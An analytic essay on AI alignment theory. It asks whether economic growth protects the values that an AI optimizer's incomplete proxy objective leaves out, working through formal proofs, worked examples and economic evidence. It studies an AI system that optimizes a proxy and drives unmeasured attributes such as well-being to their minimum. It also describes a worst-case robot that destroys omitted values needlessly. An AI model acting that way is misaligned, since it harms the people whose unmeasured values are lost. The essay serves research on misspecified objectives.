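# Where a proxy optimizer lands when the production possibility frontier expands

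## The model and the challenge from economic growth

A proxy is a simplified measure that people use in place of something they care about but find hard to measure. Schools use test scores, people who want to be healthy count their steps, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP). Designers of artificial intelligence also use a proxy whenever they give a system an objective, since nobody can write down everything that people value. An optimizer is a system that changes the world to raise its score on such an objective. *Of myths and moonshine*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), warns that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the outcome very bad. Russell compared this to the story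 of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Russell was replying to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which argues that the harm comes from the quasi-religious mythology around AI and not from the algorithms. Russell's point applies, with or without the mythology, to any system that is good at reaching its objective when that objective has something missing.

The remark is a rule of thumb, though, and doesn't explain the cause. If the objective does not depend on a variable, the optimizer has no obvious reason to move that variable up or down, let alone to an extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, similarly objects that the claim is "not immediately obvious". The claim is likely true if maximization pushes the k variables to values that would not ordinarily occur, but it may fail if those variables need only reach plausible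 values.

Scarcity is one possible cause. If raising the k variables uses up a resource that the other variables also need, the optimizer can increase its objective by taking that resource from the others, even though the objective does not depend on them.

### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built scarcity into a formal model with a human and a robot, who stand for any designer and any AI agent. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring one attribute of the world that people care about. True utility, U(s), is the value people put on a state when all L attributes count, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The human wants to make U as large as possible but can change the world only through the robot.

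The feasible set contains every state s that meets two constraints. The first is a budget, C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up more of the budget. The second is that each attribute i must be at least bᵢ, the lowest value it can physically take.

The human picks J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives the robot a proxy that depends only on these named attributes and rises with each of them. The rest are the omitted attributes (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call them "unmentioned"). People still value them, but they don't affect the robot's score.

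The robot then moves the state step by step. At each moment t it changes the attributes at some rate f(t), so that the state at time t is the starting state plus the sum of all the changes so far:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require only that every state along this path be feasible and that the robot's score approach, in the long run, the highest value that any feasible state offers. The robot is otherwise a black box and may take any route at any speed. If the path converges to a state, that state is the landing point.

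The model covers one kind of defective proxy, which Neth calls a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model. Neth distinguishes it from a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly, and from one that tracks something merely correlated with what people want. The subset proxy is a reasonable place to start, since many proxies exist because some attributes are easy to measure and others are not.

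### A recommender system with four attributes

The example that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use is a system that ranks content for the users of a platform. Its designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue (r), engagement quality (e), content diversity (d) and community well-being (w). True utility is their sum, U = r + e + d + w. The budget stands for the users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen:

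r² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder but possible, diversity is also hard, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designer's proxy therefore includes only revenue and engagement quality. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, while the proxy kept rising. True utility ended below its starting level whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

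To see why, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, every attribute has a minimum of zero, and the proxy weights its two named attributes equally. These values are assumptions, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the start only as a chronological or random ranking with high diversity and well-being, and they state neither the minimums nor the proxy's weights. Zero is the natural minimum because the model requires C to rise with each attribute, and a sum of squares does so only when the attributes are not negative. At the start, the squares add up to 90 and true utility is 18.

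The example can be drawn in two dimensions if revenue and engagement move together, and diversity and well-being do too. The horizontal axis shows the level of each named attribute, and the vertical axis shows the level of each omitted one. The feasible states form a quarter disc centered at the origin, with a radius of about 7.07. Its curved edge is the production possibility frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. The starting state, 3 across and 6 up, lies slightly inside the frontier. The unspent 10 units of budget are slack, resources that the robot can use without taking them from any attribute.

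The robot first uses the slack, which raises revenue and engagement to about 3.74 each and true utility to about 19.5. After that it has to trade, and at first the trades also raise true utility. With diversity at 6, a small cut in diversity allows a revenue gain about 1.6 times as large. When all four attributes reach 5, true utility is 20, the maximum any feasible state offers. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot keeps moving along the curve. By the time revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two attributes are at 1, a small cut in diversity allows a revenue gain only a seventh as large, and true utility has fallen to 16. The robot continues until the curve meets the horizontal axis, where revenue and engagement are at about 7.07, diversity and well-being are at zero, and true utility is about 14.1.

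A landing point like this, with at least one attribute at its minimum, is a corner solution, whereas the best state is in the middle of the curve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the corner solution doesn't depend on these particular functions: on a given budget, if the state settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum.

### The challenge

The results in the example depend on the budget staying at 100, but economies grow. New machines and methods let the same people produce more of many things at once, which economists draw as a frontier moving outward. If the recommender's budget rises from 100 to 400, the radius of the quarter-disc doubles, and the platform could have twice its starting level of every attribute (6, 6, 12 and 12) with budget to spare. Someone who accepts the model might therefore doubt that it applies much to a growing economy, since scarcity caused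 the losses in diversity and well-being, and growth relieves scarcity.

Someone who argues this way could mean that the omitted attributes will survive because there are enough resources for every attribute. Or they could mean that the omitted attributes may not survive, but people will end up with so much more of the named attributes that they will be better off anyway.

Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Neth states the challenge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep C fixed throughout, and their plans for future work cover uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality, and the preferences of several people at once, but not a growing budget. Neth comes closer. In the model, the optimizer causes every change in the world, and Neth points out that changes from other causes might keep it from driving all the omitted attributes to their minimum, though it would be unwise to rely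 on this. But Neth has in mind outside causes like natural disasters and hostile agents, which change the state of the world, whereas growth changes the constraint on that state.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) gives a well-known informal version of the idea that plenty protects values. The essay is about competitions in which every contestant must sacrifice other values to whatever wins. Alexander gives several reasons why such competitions have not already destroyed everything people care about, including excess resources, physical limitations and coordination. He compares excess resources to a whale carcass that sinks to the sea floor. The first animals to find it have plenty to eat, until others arrive and multiply and the surplus is gone. While a surplus lasts, people can pursue art and philosophy without losing to rivals who gave them up. Alexander argues that technological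 change will weaken this protection along with the other restraints.

Alexander's argument applies only partly to the model. In his argument, the surplus disappears because competitors multiply. The robot has no competitors, but it still uses up the surplus because the model requires its score to approach the highest feasible value. Slack protects an attribute only until someone finds a use for the slack, and in the recommender example the 10 spare units were used up first. One can reasonably object that real optimizers optimize less thoroughly or stop sooner, but that is an objection to requiring complete optimization, and it would be equally strong if the economy never grew.

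The challenge is also incomplete. A larger budget adds states to the feasible set, including 6, 6, 12 and 12, but the robot still chooses among them by revenue and engagement. The challenge therefore needs some further reason why the robot would choose a state with plenty of everything.

The challenge requires growth in the sense of a larger feasible set, which a rise in GDP does not prove. Neth treats GDP as an imperfect proxy for welfare. In the example above, revenue more than doubled, from 3 to about 7.07, although the frontier did not move.

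### Three separate questions

"Growth solves the problem" can be an answer to any of these:

1. Where does the optimizer land, and in particular, do the omitted attributes still end at their minimum?
2. Are people better off at the landing point than they were at the start?
3. How far is the landing point from the best that people could have had?

Neth provides a measure for each of the last two. Actual proxy loss is true utility at the starting state minus true utility at the landing point. Ideal proxy loss is true utility at the best feasible state minus true utility at the landing point. In the recommender example, with the starting values supposed above, actual loss is 18 − 14.1, or about 3.9, and ideal loss is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the starting state is itself feasible. On Neth's account, it is worth finding out what people really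 value and optimizing for that as long as the utility given up to do so does not exceed the ideal loss.

A smaller example of Neth's makes it easiest to see that the questions have separate answers. It has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, each with a minimum of zero. True utility is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy measures only happiness. The optimizer ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, wherever it starts. If both attributes start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. People end up slightly better off without beauty in the second case because beauty cannot go below zero, which limits how much the optimizer can take from it. The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Ideal loss is therefore about 2.4 from either start, while actual loss is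 1.75 from the first and −0.25 from the second.

Growth can change actual loss only by changing the landing point, because the starting state is in the past. Ideal loss also depends on the best feasible state, which improves as the frontier moves out. So people can become better off than they were at the start while falling further behind what they could have had.

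## Proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum on every frontier

The corner solution in the recommender example is an instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1. For any continuous proxy that increases with each of its named attributes, if the robot's path converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof is short and does not depend on the size of the budget.

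### The proof for a single budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue by contradiction. Suppose the path converges to a state s* where an omitted attribute, say community well-being, is still above its minimum.

1. Lower well-being by a small amount ε, without going below its minimum. The constraint function C rises with every attribute, so the cut frees some of the budget.
2. Spend the freed resources on a named attribute, say revenue. C is continuous, so a small enough increase in revenue uses only a small amount of budget, and the freed resources will pay for some increase δ greater than zero.
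3. Compare the two states. The proxy does not depend on well-being, so the cut costs the robot nothing. The proxy does rise with revenue, so the new state has a higher score than s*.
4. The model requires the robot's score to approach the highest score that any feasible state offers. If the path converged to s*, the score would converge to the score of s*, but the new state is feasible and beats it. So the path can't converge to s*.

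The same steps work for every other omitted attribute.

The proof does not use true utility in any of these steps. Neth points out that the theorem requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase with its attributes. The theorem therefore shows where the optimizer lands, but not how bad that outcome is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal".

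The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the named attributes either. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a post from Dovetail Research, adapts the same model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. Every state on the frontier, including the worst one, is the unique maximum of some proxy of this kind. In the post's example, designers train an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The agent can still end up giving up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. So whether a named attribute ends at its minimum depends on the proxy and the shape of the frontier, while an omitted attribute ends there regardless.

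### The same proof for every budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the constraint as C(s) ≤ 0, where C includes the budget. We let the budget vary by moving it to the right-hand side, which gives C(s) ≤ B. In the recommender example, C is then the sum of the four squares and B is 100.

The steps of the proof hold for any B. Cutting well-being frees resources because C rises with every attribute, the freed resources can raise revenue because C is continuous, and the comparison of scores involves only the proxy. So for every B that allows at least one feasible state, if the path converges, the omitted attributes end at their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not state this extension to all budgets as a theorem, but it follows directly from the one they do state, because C(s) − B is itself a continuous function that rises with every attribute.

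The proof applies even when the robot has plenty of resources. It requires only that the omitted attribute tie up resources that could increase a named one. When the budget is 400 and the platform has 6, 6, 12 and 12, diversity alone ties up 144 units. Moving them to revenue would raise it from 6 to about 13.4. Those 144 units are just as useful to the robot even though the platform has another 40 unspent.

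Suppose the minimums are zero and the proxy weights revenue and engagement equally. With diversity and well-being at zero, r² + e² = B, and r + e is largest when r = e = √(B/2). A budget of 100 gives (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), and a budget of 400 gives (14.14, 14.14, 0, 0). The robot spends all 300 additional units of budget on revenue and engagement.

### What a true-utility maximizer would do with the same growth

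An optimizer that maximized true utility would choose (5, 5, 5, 5) on a budget of 100 and (10, 10, 10, 10) on a budget of 400, so all four attributes would rise together. People who expect growth to be good for everything probably have this case in mind.

Economists have studied when that picture is right. Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, looks for conditions under which a maximizer chooses more of each good when the constraint set grows. An earlier draft by Quah gives a sufficient condition that is simple to check. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each good, and each further unit of a good must add no more utility than the one before and cost at least as much. The recommender example meets this condition, since true utility is a plain sum and the costs are squares. Dziewulski and Quah (2024), in *Comparative Statics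 With Linear Objectives*, characterize the utility functions for which demand rises with income.

Quah's result also covers the proxy r + e, which is a sum of separate terms, with terms of zero for diversity and well-being. The result is consistent with the robot's choice of diversity staying at zero as the budget grows, because Quah uses "increasing" to include staying the same. A larger budget doesn't lead the robot to choose less of any attribute, but it also gives the robot no reason to choose more of the attributes it was already leaving out.

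The conditions matter because a true-utility maximizer does not always choose more of every good when the frontier expands. In the *Supplement to "The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems"* (2007), Quah considers two goods. The maximizer chooses at least as much of good 2 on the new frontier if two conditions hold. First, at every level of good 2, producing an extra unit requires giving up no more of good 1 than before. Second, a unit of good 1 becomes less valuable, relative to good 2, as good 1 becomes more plentiful. If the first condition fails, the maximizer may choose less of good 2, even though the economy could now produce more of both. Quah's example is Rybczynski's theorem, in which an economy acquires more capital while product prices stay fixed, and ends up making more of one product and less of the other.

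So even when the optimizer has the right objective, growth is guaranteed to raise every attribute only if relative costs are favorable. The proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum requires no such condition.

### What the proof assumes

The proof does have assumptions of its own, and each of them could fail in a real case.

The most important assumption is that every attribute uses resources. If well-being used none, cutting it would release none, and the robot would have no reason to cut it. If well-being helped to produce revenue (complementarity), cutting it could lower the robot's score. The proof also assumes that the proxy never satiates, because a robot that didn't need more revenue would have no use for the released resources. Finally, it assumes that only the physical minimum limits the cut, since a higher floor would stop it sooner.

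Extending the proof to every budget B requires one more assumption, that an omitted attribute's minimum does not depend on B. Otherwise, the attribute would still end at its minimum on each frontier, but that level could differ between frontiers.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that assumptions like these, which require functions to strictly increase in each component, "are doing a lot of work", and that a hasty reader could think more was happening than really was. The reviewer restated Theorem 1 as the claim that if moving in some direction always increases the utility available from moving in other directions, an optimal agent will move in that direction as far as possible. The reviewer wanted linear utilities, a convex feasible region and some pictures, and raised the paper's score after learning that the authors planned to simplify the model. Another reviewer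 found it fairly obvious that a user can lose a lot when the objective covers only some attributes.

This objection seems to describe the proof fairly. Once we assume that every attribute uses resources and that more resources can always raise the proxy, little is left to prove. The objection also applies to larger budgets, since anyone who doubts that every attribute uses resources on a budget of 100 has the same reason to doubt it on a budget of 400.

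But this objection doesn't support the claim that growth protects the omitted attributes. If the result depends mostly on monotonicity, it depends little on the amount of resources. Someone who expects growth to protect these attributes has to explain how it would make one of the proof's assumptions false, and a larger B alone doesn't do that.

### Four kinds of growth

Growth in a real economy changes the size of the budget, but it can also make some things cheaper relative to others, make new extremes possible, and create new goods. The results for these cases are also derived from the model.

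If growth is even, the whole frontier moves outward in proportion, as when the recommender's budget rises from 100 to 400. The proof above covers this case.

Biased growth reduces the resources needed to produce some attributes but not others. This changes the shape of C, but the same proof works as long as the new function is continuous and still rises with every attribute. Suppose the budget stays at 100 and a new method lets the same resources produce twice as much of one attribute. If that attribute is diversity, the constraint becomes r² + e² + (d/2)² + w² ≤ 100. The rounded results below are in the order revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being.

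| Growth | Landing point of the proxy optimizer | Best state for true utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (budget 100) | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Even (budget 400) | 14.14, 14.14, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Same resources give twice the revenue | 17.89, 4.47, 0, 0 | 15.12, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78 |
| Same resources give twice the diversity | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 3.78, 3.78, 15.12, 3.78 |

When diversity becomes easier to produce, the proxy optimizer's landing point does not move, because it produces no diversity either before or after the change, even though the platform could now have far more. A true-utility maximizer would produce more diversity and cut each of the other three attributes from 5 to 3.78, which is the pattern in Rybczynski's theorem. When revenue becomes easier to produce, the proxy optimizer cuts engagement from 7.07 to 4.47, so biased growth can also reduce an attribute named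 in the proxy.

In the model, growth can keep an omitted attribute above its minimum only if maintaining that attribute no longer takes any resources. As long as it takes some, lowering the attribute frees resources for the attributes in the proxy, and a robot that optimizes completely will take even a tiny gain. If it takes none, the robot gains nothing by lowering the attribute, and the theorem no longer applies. Real optimizers may well overlook tiny gains, so an attribute that takes very few resources to maintain could survive in practice.

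A third kind of growth lowers the minimum. Fishermen with hand lines can't catch every fish in a bay, so the stock of fish has a minimum above zero. Sonar and large nets increase the catch, but they also let fishermen take fish they couldn't reach before. If a growing economy brings both changes, then by the proof, the omitted attribute ends at its new minimum, which is lower than where it would have ended in a stagnant economy.

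In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the optimizer landed at a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of zero. Suppose growth raises the budget from 20 to 40 and lowers the minimum for beauty to −2. The optimizer now lands at a happiness of about 5.31 and a beauty of −2, raising happiness by about 1 and lowering beauty by 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 also concerns low minimums. It applies when, ignoring the minimums, the states that satisfy the budget and reach at least a given level of true utility form a closed and bounded set, for every such level. Complete optimization then brings true utility down to any chosen level or lower if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof covers a constant budget. If the budget grows, the outcome depends on how fast the minimum falls relative to the budget's growth.

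Finally, growth can add new attributes that people value. Suppose the platform acquires the technology to translate posts, and users value good translations. Translation quality becomes a fifth attribute. The proxy predates the technology, so it cannot include translation quality, and the proof applies just as it does to diversity and well-being. Translation quality starts at zero and ends there, unless it raises revenue or engagement. This loss may be hard to notice because nothing people already had has declined.

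Growth that adds new goods can also make a complete proxy incomplete. Even if the proxy included every attribute in the old economy, it omits any new attribute that appears, so the designer has to keep revising it.

### The race between growth and optimization

The theorem establishes where the path ends, but not how long the robot takes to get there. Neth notes that the original result also implies nothing about the speed of convergence without further assumptions about the path. This limitation matters more when the frontier is moving, because it may move again before the robot arrives.

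If growth eventually stops, the final budget is another constant B, and the theorem applies to it. If growth never stops, the named attributes can rise forever, so the path need not converge and the theorem does not apply. Requiring only that the robot's score approach the highest score on the current frontier is too weak to force the omitted attributes to their minimum. In the recommender example, suppose the robot holds diversity and well-being at 1 each forever and spends the rest of its budget on revenue and engagement. Its score falls short of the maximum by about 0.14 on a budget of 100, about 0.07 on a budget of 400, and about 0.014 on a budget of 10,000, so the shortfall shrinks toward zero even though the two omitted attributes never fall.

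This happens because each further unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the last, so moving the 2 units of budget held by diversity and well-being to revenue would add less and less of it. The exception is small. On a budget of 10,000, revenue and engagement are at about 71 each while diversity and well-being are still at 1, and nothing in the model requires the robot to leave them even that much. A robot that reached the maximum score on each frontier would leave them at zero. The exception also depends on revenue using more budget per unit as it rises. If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ B, where x is named and y is omitted, each unit of y above its minimum reduces the x available to the robot by a full unit, however large B is. If the score gets ever closer to the maximum, y must then approach its minimum.

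How fast an omitted attribute falls toward its minimum depends on how the robot behaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an "efficient" robot, which destroys no resources. A feasible state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state scores at least as high while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting level and at least one attribute closer. In simpler terms, the robot "will not purposelessly decrease the value of unmentioned attributes" (the paper's supplementary material, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, 2020).

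The paper uses this robot to show that a well-chosen proxy can do some good for a while. If the proxy includes the attributes in which a unit of budget adds most to true utility, small efficient moves that raise the proxy also raise true utility. This is why the robot's first trades in the recommender example were improvements.

The definition implies that an efficient robot cuts an omitted attribute only when it has no slack left. Suppose it had cut one while some of the budget was unspent. It could then use the slack to raise that attribute slightly, back toward its starting level. The score would be the same and the state would be closer to the start, so the original state was not efficient.

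Growth creates slack, so with an efficient robot the outcome depends on how fast the frontier expands compared with how fast the robot raises the named attribute. Suppose the proxy names x and omits y, both start at 5, the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, and y has a minimum of 1. The robot raises x by 1 a year for as long as it can.

- If the budget doesn't grow, every unit of x has to come from y, and y reaches its minimum in 4 years.
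- If the budget grows by 0.5 a year, growth pays for half of each increase in x. The other half comes from y, which reaches its minimum in 8 years.
- If the budget grows by 1 a year, growth pays for all of it, and y stays at 5.

In general, if the robot raises x by v a year and the budget grows by a smaller amount g, y takes (5 − 1)/(v − g) years to reach its minimum. Temporary growth only delays this, in this example by one year for each extra unit of budget that arrives before y reaches its minimum.

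In the case where y survives, x is at 5 + t after t years, while the highest feasible level of x is 9 + t. The robot is always 4 units short of the maximum, so it does not meet the requirement of complete optimization. It leaves y above its minimum because it raises x only as fast as the budget grows. A robot that raised x by 2 a year would bring y to its minimum in 4 years, even with the budget growing by 1 a year.

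Economies usually grow by a percentage, so the budget eventually outpaces a robot with a constant speed, but this may happen too late to keep y above its minimum. If the budget of 10 grows by 3 percent a year, y reaches its minimum of 1 in about 6 years, and the budget doesn't start growing by a full unit a year until about year 41. If efficiency only rules out pointless cuts, y then stays at 1. Under the formal definition, which measures distance from the original state, the robot would have to use the new slack to bring y back toward 5. There is also no good reason to expect the robot's speed to stay constant, since the technology that enlarges the budget may speed up the robot too.

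Even when growth is fast enough to keep y from falling, y only stays at its starting level. An efficient robot never raises an omitted attribute above that level, because doing so would move the state further from the start without improving the score. It would also reverse a rise that had some other cause. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar problem about a different robot in the paper, which has to keep all omitted attributes constant. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, that robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The efficient robot has the same problem because its definition counts both increases and decreases as distance from the start.

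The argument so far assumes that the robot wastes nothing, which the basic model does not require. In the proof of their Proposition 3, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that raises a named attribute at a small rate ε while cutting an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. With ε at 0.01, the robot in the example would raise x by 0.01 a year and cut y by 100 a year, so y would reach its minimum in about two weeks. Growth makes no difference here, because the robot isn't cutting y to free up resources for x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a designer who has to plan for the worst possible robot cannot guarantee any gain and does best to switch it off immediately.

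## Whether a larger output makes up for the loss

An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without leaving people worse off. If a town closes its last tram line to pay for a much larger bus service, tram travel falls to zero, but residents may still get around better than before. Whether people lose overall depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and how well increases in the named attributes can replace it.

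### How far true utility can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss has no limit. They call optimization u-costly if true utility ends at u or lower on every path that brings the proxy to its highest feasible value. In full, their Theorem 2 is that these two statements are equivalent:

1. For every level u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every level u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its named attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold β such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < β.

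A compact set contains its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. The set in the first statement contains every state that fits the budget and is worth at least u, including states with attributes below their physical minimums. Loosely, its compactness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable.

The example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) meets this condition. True utility is x + y and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so neither attribute can exceed about 4.32. If true utility is at least 0, neither attribute can be below about −4.32, so the set of such states is bounded.

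The first statement implies the second by the same exchange of resources that proves Theorem 1. For any level u, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u, because the set is compact. If that state has more than the minimum of an omitted attribute, the robot can cut the attribute slightly and use the freed resources on a named one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The robot's score has to approach the highest feasible value, so the robot ends up among the states worth less than u.

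The theorem generally still applies after growth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition for compactness, which has three parts. True utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The utility that an attribute adds per unit of budget must never rise as the attribute increases, and must shrink toward zero. The cost of a further unit of any attribute must stay above some positive level. The condition does not depend on the size of the budget, so an economy that meets it on one frontier meets it on every larger one.

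A larger economy can make up for a larger loss. In the example of happiness and beauty, the landing point on a budget of 20 is worth 0 or less only if the minimum for beauty is about −4.3 or lower. On a budget of 1,000, the minimum has to be about −10 or lower. (The figures for larger budgets, here and below, come from putting larger values of B into the published models.) Each doubling of the budget adds about one unit of happiness at the landing point, which makes up for one more unit of lost beauty. But if the technology behind the growth also lowers the minimum for beauty by one unit at each doubling, true utility stays at about 4.3 however large the economy becomes.

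### Two objections and two replacements

Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only what would happen if the minimums were low, and they might not be. The example of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet the optimizer left people slightly better off when both attributes started at 2.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every true utility function that has a lower bound. Suppose no state can be worth less than −100, and take u = −100. Every state is worth at least u, so the set in the first statement is everything that fits the budget. Lowering an attribute never breaks the budget, so that set extends to minus infinity and is not compact. Neth considers this exclusion implausible, because a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

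The exclusion is hard to avoid given what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to prove. If utility cannot fall below −100, no optimizer can make it arbitrarily low. So the proof is sound, but "arbitrarily low" seems too demanding as a definition of harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
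- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.

The optimizer lands with all omitted attributes at their minimum. Under Minimal Balance, this landing point is worse than the best state, so ideal proxy loss is positive. Under Actual Balance, it is also worse than the starting state, so actual proxy loss is positive. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but not the reverse.

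Both conditions refer to feasible states, and growth adds feasible states. As the economy grows, better states without the omitted attribute become feasible, and Actual Balance fails once one of them is as good as the initial state.

Neth defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. He claims that if the papers had as little significance as possible, research success would be lower than it is now, "no matter how many papers we publish". This claim is stronger than Actual Balance, which covers only the numbers of papers that the department could publish with its present resources. Even if Actual Balance holds, enough growth might make up for the lost significance, unless the stronger claim is also true.

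### Happiness and beauty in a growing economy

Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a true utility of 6, and beauty cannot go below zero. With a budget of B, the optimizer lands where happiness is log₂(B − 1) and beauty is zero. The best state has both attributes at log₂(B/2).

| Budget | True utility at the landing point | True utility at the best state | Actual proxy loss | Ideal proxy loss |
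|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 5.29 | 8.64 | 0.71 | 3.36 |
| 65 | 6.00 | 10.04 | 0 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 9.96 | 17.93 | −3.96 | 7.97 |

Once the budget passes 65, people are better off than they were at the start, even though they have no beauty. The budget has to more than triple first, because each further unit of happiness uses twice as much of it as the last.

Over the same range, people fall further behind what they could have had. Each doubling of the budget raises the value of the landing point, where only happiness can rise, by about one unit, and that of the best state, where both attributes rise, by about two. Ideal loss therefore grows by about one unit per doubling and has no upper limit. Minimal Balance holds at every budget in the table, but Actual Balance fails at budgets of 65 and above.

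The recommender system from the earlier sections behaves similarly. Utility at the landing point returns to its starting value of 18 when the budget reaches 162, and rises to 28.3 at a budget of 400. Ideal loss also rises, from 5.9 at a budget of 100 to 11.7 at 400. Growing the budget from 100 to 400 therefore leaves the platform's users better off, even though diversity and well-being are both at zero.

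How much the rising ideal loss matters depends on the scale of true utility. Neth considers a version of the example where true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states in the same order as x + y, so the landing point and the best state are unchanged, and the landing point still overtakes the start at a budget of 65. But ideal loss now falls from about 0.013 at a budget of 20 to about 0.002 at a budget of 65, because the true utility of both states approaches 1.

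The claim that people end up better off than they started needs only a ranking of states, but the claim that they fall further and further behind also requires a unit of utility to mean the same thing to rich people as to poor ones. Neth's definitions of proxy loss assume such a scale. Someone who thinks that value levels off once people have enough could accept the rest of the model and still deny that growth increases the loss from the omission.

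### How easily one attribute replaces another

In both examples true utility is a plain sum, so a unit of happiness always makes up for a lost unit of beauty. This is the most favorable assumption for growth. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one attribute makes up for another, and economists often use a utility function in which it is constant. With equal weights, that function is

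U = (½x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is infinite, the attributes are perfect substitutes and U is their ordinary average. As σ approaches 1, U approaches the geometric mean, √(xy). At σ = 0.5, U is the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), which is never more than twice the smaller attribute.

In an example with the simplest possible budget, x + y ≤ B, y has a minimum of 1 and the proxy includes only x. Both attributes start at 5 on a budget of 10, so true utility starts at 5 for any elasticity. The optimizer lands at x = B − 1 and y = 1.

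| Elasticity of substitution | Landing point, B = 10 | Landing point, B = 26 | Landing point, B = 100 | Budget at which people regain their starting utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (average) | 5 | 13 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.7 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 25.9 | About 14 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 3 | 5 | 9.9 | 26 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.92 | 1.98 | Never |

The best feasible state splits the budget equally and is worth B/2 in every row. With perfect substitutes, the landing point is equally good, so there is no loss of either kind, and any growth makes people better off than before. With the geometric mean, they are better off than before only if the budget exceeds 26. With the harmonic mean, true utility at the landing point never reaches 2, however much the economy grows. The optimizer keeps supplying x, even though people would give up almost all of their x for a little more y.

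Growth can make up for the loss only if the elasticity is high enough, and the threshold depends on the minimum. In this example, with a minimum of 1, the threshold is about 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1, growth eventually makes up for the loss but may take a very long time. At an elasticity of 0.8, for example, the budget has to reach about 78. If the minimum is zero, the threshold is exactly 1. Enough growth always makes up for the loss above that threshold, but at or below it the landing point is worth nothing on any budget.

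Theorem 2 does not cover the last two rows, because the geometric and harmonic means of positive attributes are bounded below by zero. Actual Balance does cover them, and it holds until the budget reaches 26 with the geometric mean and however large the budget gets with the harmonic mean. In effect, Neth's claim about insignificant papers is that publications and significance are poor substitutes for each other.

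### Evidence on real values

Economists can estimate an elasticity of substitution from how much more people would pay for an attribute as they get richer. Under the constant-elasticity function, if consumption of market goods rises by 1 percent and the amount of forest stays the same, the price people would pay for a little more forest rises by 1/σ percent. That price rises only slightly with income if market goods replace forests easily, but faster than income if they replace forests badly.

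In *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies that surveyed people on what they would pay for benefits from nature, such as clean air, flood protection and scenery. They found that when income rises by 1 percent, willingness to pay rises by about 0.59 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72). The corresponding elasticity of substitution is 1.70 (interval 1.38 to 2.22).

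With an elasticity in that interval, growth in the example above would make up for the loss once the budget reached somewhere between about 13 and 16. This is the best evidence for the view that growth compensates.

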